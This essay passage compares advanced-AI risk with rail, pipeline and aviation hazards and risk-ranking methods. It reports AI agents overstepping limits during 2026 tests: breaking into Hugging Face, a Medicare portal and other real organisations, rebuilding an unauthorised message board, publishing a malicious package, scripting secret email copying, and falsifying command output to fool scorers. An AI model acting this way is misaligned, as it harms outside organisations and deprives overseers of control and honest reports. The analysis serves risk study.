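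Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, and OpenAI connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for exposed credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face's defences therefore seem to have limited the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the main model.

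Warnings preceded the Hugging Face breach, as they did many of the railway and aircraft accidents. An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Agents then overloaded the shared service until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board by a different method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

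### Breaches at three other organisations

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, the first in April.

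In all six runs, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises. The models treated the real computers they found as part of the exercise.

In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model's reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but this did not make it stop. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's automatic security removed the package after about an hour. The third model, built by Anthropic for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets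 and broke into one, but stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developer intends. This fairly describes how they began, but it is less convincing for the four runs that continued after the model had recognised a real company. Anthropic itself judges that Mythos 5 went too far by publishing its package. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

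### The Medicare portal and later cases

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for answers during a test entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It obtained non-public data, though OpenAI says this included no personal health records. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

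At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company had not reported it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. By then it was monitoring models in training in real time, which had allowed it to report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

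*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents involving financial, medical, and government data* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents as critical and took months to discover or disclose them. Other developers' models may behave similarly. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (AndreyEx), a second-hand Russian account, describes an outside experiment in October in which about 40 agents probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI. The experimenters had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. The experimenters identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

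On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If so, a safety improvement introduced a new fault, as repairs and upgrades did on several railways.

### What the incidents show about catastrophe

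The incidents show that agents can escape the limits set by a leading developer, cooperate in large numbers and break into real organisations, and that developers may take weeks to notice. None of the reports mentions a death or physical damage, and the agents were trying to complete or cheat at their assigned tasks. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Agents falsified the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, but the falsifications the investigators saw were tests that anyone could easily notice.

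The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic put on released models. Both companies believe those safeguards would have caught or blocked this behaviour, but they have an interest in saying so.

Three of the six steps to loss of control have happened, but the remaining three may be much harder. If each had a one-in-ten chance, and the chances were independent, all three would happen in only one in 1,000 cases. But they may not be independent, because greater capability might make a model better at hiding, surviving a shutdown and gaining power. This is the problem of common-cause failure again, and it makes multiplying small probabilities as unsafe here as it is for two sensors with a shared power supply.

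### The two kinds of hazard side by side

| | Trains, pipelines, aircraft and rigs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the record | Independent investigations of major accidents, some data on exposure | Mostly developers' own reports, very little data on exposure |
| Worst credible loss | Hundreds of deaths in one accident, perhaps more if one fault or attack hits many machines | Human extinction, if disputed arguments are correct |
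| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, but authorities can ground a fleet or close a line | Developers regained control in 2026, but might not if a model spread beyond their computers |
| Speed | Seconds on an aircraft, hours on a pipeline | Hours or days in 2026, years for gradual erosion |
| Adapts to safeguards | No, unless a human attacker is involved | Yes, to some extent |
| Trend | Safer in aviation and on British railways, unclear for pipelines and rigs | Abilities growing quickly, accident rate unknown |
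| Learning by trial and error | Possible, although companies often ignore warnings | Possible for small failures, disputed for the largest |

The record on AI is much weaker than the number of published incidents suggests. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the dates that outside investigators examined, and the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, compiled by the AI security company Manifold Security. Developers and other companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents, and fully explained the root cause in only 24 per cent of them.

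California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). The 59 incidents, the 80 losses of control and the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified are counts of different things, so they can't show whether the problem is growing. Many cases were also found because companies started searching old logs after July.

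Better reporting may help. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's review is more useful than a list of incidents alone because it gives the number of runs. But the rate of one breach in 23,500 runs applies only to those models and tests, and is not an estimate of how often AI will cause a disaster.

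Inattention was a bigger problem than speed in 2026. The agents took days to work their way into Hugging Face, long enough for people to intervene if anyone had been watching. The attack resembles the Marshall oil spill more than the 737 MAX crashes because there was time to act. Faster agents, or more of them, could leave people too little time.

A more basic difference is that AI agents can work around a repair, which a faulty track circuit cannot do. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, its agents lost their message board and soon made another. Human attackers can also adapt, so security specialists are familiar with the problem. But developers normally expect their own system to stay the same while they correct a fault, and this may not be true of AI agents.

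### What reliability engineering can and cannot contribute

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil. It examines how far the oil industry's methods apply to AI and gives the author's own views.

The distinction between evident failures and hidden ones, such as the wiring faults in Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, also applies to AI. Developers test a model for dishonesty by giving it situations where it could gain from deceiving them. If they then train the model to pass these tests, it may become honest, or it may stay dishonest and get better at passing. In the second case, training would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Ordinary maintenance doesn't usually do this, though it can miss faults that are already hidden.

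The engineer also recommends two habits from industry: asking what the worst credible outcome is, and estimating residual risk, the risk left after all the safeguards are in place. As of late 2025, the engineer knew of no major AI developer that had published anything like a concrete estimate of residual risk.

The usual way of calculating how likely an accident is does not carry over to advanced AI. Refinery engineers have years or decades of data on their valves and pumps, and they understand how one failure leads to another. AI developers have test scores that measure ability, not the likelihood of an accident. The essay concludes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people.

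The essay compares the risk from AI with three thresholds. Well-run American oil companies routinely accept at most, very roughly, a one in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. A 5 per cent chance of extinction from AI would be about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because the 5 per cent covers a whole field over an unstated period and leaves out the benefits of AI.

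A more serious weakness is the reason for putting extinction on the list. The engineer excludes a meteor strike on a refinery as not credible, but includes extinction by AI because people widely acknowledge that it could happen. The critics dispute that it is credible. The method can't settle this dispute, because it only helps organise a decision after people have agreed on which outcomes to take seriously.

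### How likely do experts think it is?

The figure of 5 per cent comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Answers varied widely, and between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, again depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent, whereas the reliability engineer considers extinction extremely likely.

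These numbers are informed people's beliefs, not measurements, but it matters that many of those people don't consider the risk negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so they think the estimates are too poorly grounded to guide policy.

The lack of past AI catastrophes doesn't settle the comparison either. By the 3/T rule, after three years without a catastrophe we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was no higher than about one a year. After thirty years, the limit would fall to about one in ten years. The rule assumes a constant rate, but the record of models that could not have escaped a sandbox is little evidence about newer ones that can. The record is also a poor guide to extinction risk, because any surviving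 observer would see no past extinction, whatever the risk.

The absence of a record for advanced AI is not evidence that the risk is high. It means only that the upper limit on the risk is weak, and the true risk could be zero. Estimates therefore have to rely more on arguments about how AI systems behave, and people disagree about those arguments.

### Advanced AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences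 like this make hospitals cautious. A company would likewise try an AI system in minor roles before trusting it with anything dangerous, and a system that ignored common sense would fail early.

They also argue that most defences should be close to the target. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can block a fraudulent email whoever wrote it. For similar reasons they favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as early warning, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because one flaw in a widely used model could then affect everyone who depended on it.

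The 2026 incidents give this view some support. Hugging Face had revoked the credentials before OpenAI asked, and a public registry automatically removed Anthropic's malicious package. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks responded by limiting what their own agents can access and how long they can run, although no bank had suffered such an incident.

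But the argument does not fully account for these incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing before 2026, expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI and only secondarily from developing it. The agents were still in training or testing, and nobody had given them access to Hugging Face or Medicare. Slow and careful adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented the incidents. Several victims had also noticed nothing, so defences near the target were less reliable than the argument requires.

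Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the concern. The analogy is good, but it doesn't support ignoring the risk, because astronomers took the 2 per cent chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

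### A first failure that nobody survives

Other researchers think advanced AI is a different kind of hazard. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected what they found. This works only if enough people survive each failure to learn from it and can still change the system afterwards, which would not be the case if a failure killed everyone or left an AI system permanently in control. The FAA already applies a milder version of this reasoning when it requires protection against catastrophic failures it never expects to see.

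Small failures may also be poor preparation for a large one. A model with little power gains little by hiding its behaviour, so its mistakes are easy to see. If a more capable model could tell when it was being tested, it might behave well until it had enough power to resist correction. The reasoning Anthropic published shows that models already consider whether their surroundings are real, though Mythos 5 reached the wrong answer. On this view, July 2026 was a fortunate case, because the agents mainly tried to fool an automatic scorer and made little attempt to fool the people who later read the logs.

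The argument depends on several steps that nobody has observed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that developers can inspect a model's internals, and that better AI will also be better at catching deception. Events in 2026 partly support them, since the first serious failures were survivable and developers did respond. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. Still, the railways show that learning from survivable failures can be unreliable. After near collisions at Rosslyn, Washington's metro identified a better test, but nine people died four years later because the lesson had not reached the technicians.

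The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether dangerous AI systems will keep having small, visible failures before a large one. If they do, the methods that made flying safe should also work for AI, provided that companies act on the warnings. If they don't, a developer would need strong evidence that a system is safe before building it, and testing alone could not provide that evidence.

### Weak infrastructure as a path to catastrophe

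The two kinds of hazard also overlap. An AI system that escaped control, or a person misusing one, would find many targets in badly protected infrastructure. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's models got into systems through weak passwords and other basic flaws, and OpenAI's agents used credentials left exposed on the internet. The industrial devices that run pipelines and power stations are often harder to update than the systems these AIs broke into.

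Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk extends this idea to catastrophes in which no single failure has to be catastrophic. Suppose that operators lose their manual skills because AI does the routine work, that many companies rely on the same few models, and that attacks on power and communications become more common. Society might cope with any one of these, but together they could leave it unable to recover from a long power cut. Ordinary accidents have involved small versions of this process. The Air France pilots had never practised hand-flying at high altitude, and the four computers on Deepwater Horizon all depended on one ram.

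This view is useful in practice because the same repairs help against ordinary faults, human attackers and AI. A mechanical valve, for example, can protect against a dangerous command whatever sent it. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites from agents, but this advice is harder to accept because agents from Kwon's own company had just broken into some of those websites.

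Better infrastructure would not block every path to harm from AI. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws, which the victims could not have fixed in advance. An AI system might also gain influence through money or persuasion, without controlling any physical equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about slow, systemic harm, but they doubt that it would lead to extinction and think Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers. A society that gradually loses resilience would at least have years to notice, although the pipeline and metro companies in the accident reports often had years of warning too and still had accidents.

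## How should priorities among the hazards be set?

How much to spend on a hazard depends on both its size and how much harm a given sum would prevent. Safety regulators have methods for working this out. They give usable answers for train collisions, but for advanced AI the answers depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

### Expected loss and the value of a life

Expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a railway has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a collision that kills 20 people, and a 1 in 100 chance of a collision that kills 100. Its expected loss is 2 + 1 = 3 deaths a year. The calculation assumes that we know the probabilities, and that 100 deaths in one accident are no worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents.

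American regulators use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $60 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $6 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $6 million. Economists usually infer such figures from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs, assuming that workers understand the danger. The method also covers only small risks to people alive now, so regulators can't use it to value preventing everyone from dying, or to decide how to count people who would otherwise have been born later.

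Some regulators are less willing to tolerate many deaths in one accident than the same number spread across small ones. The traditional Dutch guideline for a hazardous plant allows an accident that kills ten or more people to happen once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in ten million years, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times as rare. There is some reason for this stricter limit, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community. But the limit can also lead a government to spend more on preventing one death in a disaster than one death in a minor accident. Nobody designed the guideline for extinction. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow one such event in about 64 billion trillion years, and no evidence could show that any technology meets that limit.

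British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, a company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive generally considers a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 intolerable for a worker, whatever the benefits, and above one in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below one in a million, it usually requires no further reduction. The disproportion test deliberately favours safety, but companies can apply it only if they can estimate how much risk each measure removes.

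Charities that choose between very different problems often rank them by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplied together, these give the good that an extra dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The third factor is neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10 per cent, but those of a $1 billion field by only 0.1 per cent. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it, in which case the second factor, tractability, will be close to zero. Engineers can estimate all three factors for train protection, but estimates of tractability for loss of control over AI are mostly guesswork.

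### How risk matrices can misrank hazards

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of doing the arithmetic. This is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a grid can put hazards in the wrong order.

His simplest example is a grid of four cells, with likelihood and severity each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A hazard that is low on both scales counts as low risk, one that is high on both counts as high risk, and the rest are medium. In the example, more severe hazards are less likely, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is "low", with an expected loss of 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.65 is "medium",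 but its expected loss is only 0.065. Every medium hazard has an expected loss below 0.125 and every low one is above it, so the matrix always ranks the two groups in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them at random.

Recolouring the matrix can't remove the problem completely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the proof. Hazards with the same expected loss, n, lie on the curve likelihood = n ÷ severity, which slopes downwards. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so these curves cut across them. Suppose a green cell borders a red one at a severity of 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.9 is green, with an expected loss of 0.44. One with severity 0.51 and likelihood 0.6 is red, with an expected loss of only 0.31. A matrix that reliably separates its highest and lowest categories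 therefore can't have a red cell next to a green one.

Cox also proved that such a matrix can't have a red cell in the bottom row or the left-hand column, because those cells include hazards with almost no expected loss. If we also require that small changes don't move a hazard straight from green to red and that equal risks have the same colour as far as possible, a grid of nine cells can be coloured in only one way. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner is red and the other three cells are yellow.

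This is a problem for ranking AI catastrophe and train crashes on the same grid. If the bottom row covers all probabilities from one in 1,000 down to zero, extinction risks of one in 1,000 and one in a trillion fall in the same cell. No single colour suits both, because green would dismiss the first risk and red would exaggerate the second.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's example requires. The matrix still ranked the infections in broadly the right order, and the researchers could produce an error only by inventing extra data points. But its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not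 determine them.

Calculated risks can mislead too. The researchers calculated an expected harm of 0.1 for HIV and 3 for TT virus, which they class as needing little or no treatment. TT virus ranks higher because it is far more common and the researchers judged HIV to be only 10,000 times as severe. A high enough severity estimate for HIV would reverse the order.

Risk matrices remain popular despite these problems. Taggart and Wilke (2025) report in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that public warnings around the world increasingly use them. Most of the oil industry papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, according to JPT.

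### Positive train control after Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that text messages had distracted the commuter train's engineer. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on 16 October that year. It ordered railroads to install positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

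With PTC, a computer on the locomotive receives signal and track data by radio and calculates where the train must start slowing. If the engineer doesn't brake in time, the computer applies the brakes. The NTSB had asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to look into this kind of protection as early as 1970, after a collision in Connecticut killed four people.

The FRA published its estimates of PTC's costs and benefits in December 2009, in *Positive Train Control Systems Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Roskind, 2009). Roskind, the agency's economist, began with ordinary accidents that PTC could have prevented, which cost about $64 million a year. Many of the worst accidents were missing from his database because investigators had recorded their cause as "under investigation". He therefore added five major accidents from a 40-year period, which together killed 106 people. Four came from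 a newspaper's list, and the fifth was Chatsworth.

Roskind put the cost of Chatsworth at $383 million. He valued the 25 deaths at $6 million each, or $150 million, and the injuries at $220 million. Damage, delays and the emergency response made up the rest. He had a similar estimate for a 2005 collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, where leaking chlorine killed nine people. The two accidents cost an average of $16.8 million per death, and he assumed the same for the other three accidents. This added $45 million a year, for a total of about $109 million.

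He then assumed that other safety measures had already dealt with a quarter of this cost and that PTC would prevent 80 per cent of the rest. On those assumptions, PTC would save $65 million a year, which includes preventing about four deaths. The table compares costs and benefits over 20 years. Economists discount later costs and benefits because money is worth more the sooner you have it, and the FRA did the calculation at two discount rates.

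| | Discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of PTC | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Safety benefits | $0.67 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Cost per dollar of safety benefit | $20 | $22 |

No reasonable change in the assumptions would close the gap. Even with Roskind's lowest cost estimate, PTC would cost about $14 for each dollar of safety benefit at the 3 per cent rate. Doubling the values assigned to lives and injuries would still leave the benefits at less than a tenth of the expected cost. The benefits would equal the cost only if a life were valued at about $165 million, with injuries scaled up in proportion.

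The railroads missed the original deadline, and Congress extended it. In December 2020, the FRA announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of route where the law required it. Before then, trains derailed at excessive speed in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, and at DuPont, Washington, in 2017, killing three. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have prevented both. In February 2018, two Amtrak crew members died at Cayce, South Carolina, when a switch set the wrong way sent their train into a parked freight train. Workers had taken the signals there out of service to upgrade them for PTC.

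These cases show the harm caused by the delay, but not how many deaths PTC has prevented since 2020. Roskind's five major accidents in 40 years average one every eight years. At that rate, there would be a 47 per cent chance of having none in any six years, even without PTC, so a few years without a major accident are weak evidence that it works. Britain's longer experience with automatic braking is better evidence that such systems prevent collisions, but British railways had different equipment and traffic.

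### Was the mandate a mistake?

The case that the PTC mandate was a mistake rests mainly on the FRA's own figures. Roskind wrote that the costs would "far exceed" the benefits, but that the law gave the agency no choice. Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, found no analysis of the problem's causes, of alternatives or of their costs and benefits in the congressional hearings and reports on the act. Congress already had a study it could have used, *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004), which it had requested from the FRA. Even the British rule, which favours safety, would probably not have required PTC. HSE has suggested that a cost of up to about ten times the benefit may be proportionate for the highest risks, and PTC's cost was about 20 times the benefit on the FRA's figures.

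PTC might also have benefits that the safety estimate leaves out. Roskind thought that better control of speed might save 5 per cent of the fuel used on main-line journeys, worth about $440 million a year. More reliable deliveries might also move freight from trucks to trains, which have fewer accidents for the same load and distance. With all these gains, PTC could pay for itself within 20 to 25 years. But the gains depended on additional systems that railroads had not yet made to work, and Roskind warned that in the early years PTC might even reduce the number of trains a line could carry.

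Supporters can also fairly argue that 40 years of accidents may not include the worst possible one, such as a large chlorine leak in a city. But such accidents would have to be frequent to change the result. At Roskind's average cost per death, PTC would need to prevent about 50 more deaths a year to close the gap, equivalent to preventing one disaster every 20 years that would kill 1,000 people.

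Another defence of PTC is that cancelling it would not have freed $13 billion for better safety measures. Private railroads were paying much of the cost, and they might have spent the money on track or given it to shareholders. This weakens the complaint that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere, although it doesn't make PTC good value.

Judging by the published figures, Congress was right to want automatic braking but required too much of it too quickly. It could have started with busy passenger lines and the main chemical routes, then used the results to decide whether to continue. The FRA later narrowed the requirements, and according to GAO, amendments in 2012 were expected to save between $620 million and $818 million over 20 years.

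A measure that would be poor value as a new system can be worth adding to an existing one. A later study for the Federal Railroad Administration found that using the existing PTC system to stop trains from hitting the end of the track might be worth the extra cost under some conditions.

### Fifty deaths a year against extinction

The risks in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a recorded hazard kills 50 people every year. An AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people has the same expected deaths per year if its yearly chance is about six in a billion (8,000,000,000 × 0.00000000625 = 50).

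Suppose also that we have $100 million a year to spend. Spent on the recorded hazard, it would prevent a tenth of the deaths, or five a year. Spent on AI safety, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 per cent, which prevents half a death a year on average. The recorded hazard should then come first by a factor of ten, although the two have the same expected loss. The ranking reverses if the probability of catastrophe is higher:

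| Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Cut in that chance needed to match five deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 in a billion | 50 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 | 0.001% |

The last row roughly matches the superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years. Anyone who accepts even this relatively low figure will rank AI first on expected loss, unless they think safety spending achieves almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the figure has no sound basis, so the row should not guide policy.

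An expected-loss calculation gives a lot of weight to the most pessimistic view that we can't quite rule out. Suppose we are 99 per cent confident that the yearly chance is about six in a billion, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The weighted average is about 16 in a billion, or about 130 expected deaths a year, and about 80 of those deaths come from the 1 per cent chance that the higher figure is right.

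We should be just as unsure about what the spending would achieve. A safety programme might help developers build dangerous models sooner. If it had a 60 per cent chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by a tenth, the average reduction would be only 2 per cent. In the first row of the table, that would prevent one expected death a year, compared with five for the recorded hazard.

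### Recorded harm or irreversible loss?

Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) argue in *AI Dangers* that real harms should come before imagined ones. They think much of the argument for extinction by superintelligent AI rests on "mere logical possibility". Because countless disasters are logically possible, they say we should respond to those whose risk we can estimate and whose underlying science we understand. They think climate change and gene editing meet this test, but superintelligence does not.

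Among present harms, they worry most about unemployment, not accidents. They cite predictions that automation could eliminate up to half of jobs in some Western economies within a few decades. This is also a forecast, so they are distinguishing forecasts based on existing technology from forecasts that assume something much more powerful. Part of their case is out of date. In 2017 they could point out that AI succeeded only at narrow tasks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 planned and cooperated for days. The attack connects the concern about superintelligence to systems that exist, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is coming.

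In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that we shouldn't ignore a risk just because we don't yet understand it well. The worse an outcome would be, he argues, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Someone who wants to dismiss an extinction risk therefore needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. Similarly, hospitals examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

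Price also gives a reason to distrust confident dismissals. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers who worked on the shuttle put it at about one in 100. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit for an AI that could threaten the species. But AI has nothing equivalent to a flight, so the limit means little until someone decides whether it applies to each year, each model or each task.

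His principle is a convincing reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI should receive more money than train protection, because that also depends on what the money would achieve.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that an existential risk threatens humanity's entire future, so the loss would include everyone who might have lived later. He estimates this at more than 10¹⁶ lives, even if people never leave Earth. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth at least 100 million lives. He proposes a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. People can recover and learn from a train crash, but they could not do so after extinction.

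This argument lets a large enough number of lives outweigh any doubt. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless you hand over your wallet. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the number is big enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Similarly, nobody could check whether a project had reduced extinction risk by one in 100 million, so the supporters of almost any project could claim that it had. Price replies that we should consider the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities experts give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This answers the mugging comparison for AI if the experts' estimates are meaningful, but it doesn't justify calculations that depend on a probability of one in 100 million.

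The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. One reason is that surviving this century is worth less if the following centuries are just as dangerous. Suppose a century of human life has value v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. If each later century is better than the last by a fixed amount, then reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

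f × v ÷ r

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, removing all of this century's risk is worth five centuries like the present one, according to an article by Thorstad published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre. That is a large value, but far less than 10¹⁶ lives. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, removing it would be worth 1,000 centuries. So people who think extinction is likely should value work to reduce the risk less than people who think it is unlikely, as Harris explains in *Summary*. Bostrom's defenders can avoid this conclusion only if they think the danger will fall sharply once humanity survives the present period. The objection also applies only to future generations. The eight billion people alive now would still count in full, and the illustration above used only them.

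Some philosophers who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future reject his rule too. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) say the rule assumes that the future will be either nearly worthless or close to the best possible. If many outcomes lie in between, decisions such as which values to build into AI could matter as much as survival.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, think it is a mistake to treat these concerns as separate, partly because present decisions limit future ones. For example, a government that never requires companies to report small AI failures will lack the staff and data to deal with a large one. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks the dispute between the two camps is the wrong one to focus on. *Bridging the gap* proposes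 an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for when people support the same policy for different reasons.

But this agreement helps only with policies that both sides want. Other measures address only one kind of hazard, such as replacing a corroded pipeline or testing whether a model hides its intentions. An organisation with a limited budget still has to choose between these measures, and the overlap between the two agendas doesn't help it choose.

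### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics have also complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. The researcher Kate Crawford, quoted in Baum (2016), called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint in 2023.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the same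 style so that only the subject would differ.

People who read about extinction became more likely to think AI could cause it, with ratings rising by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that measured this. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not appear in the larger third experiment.

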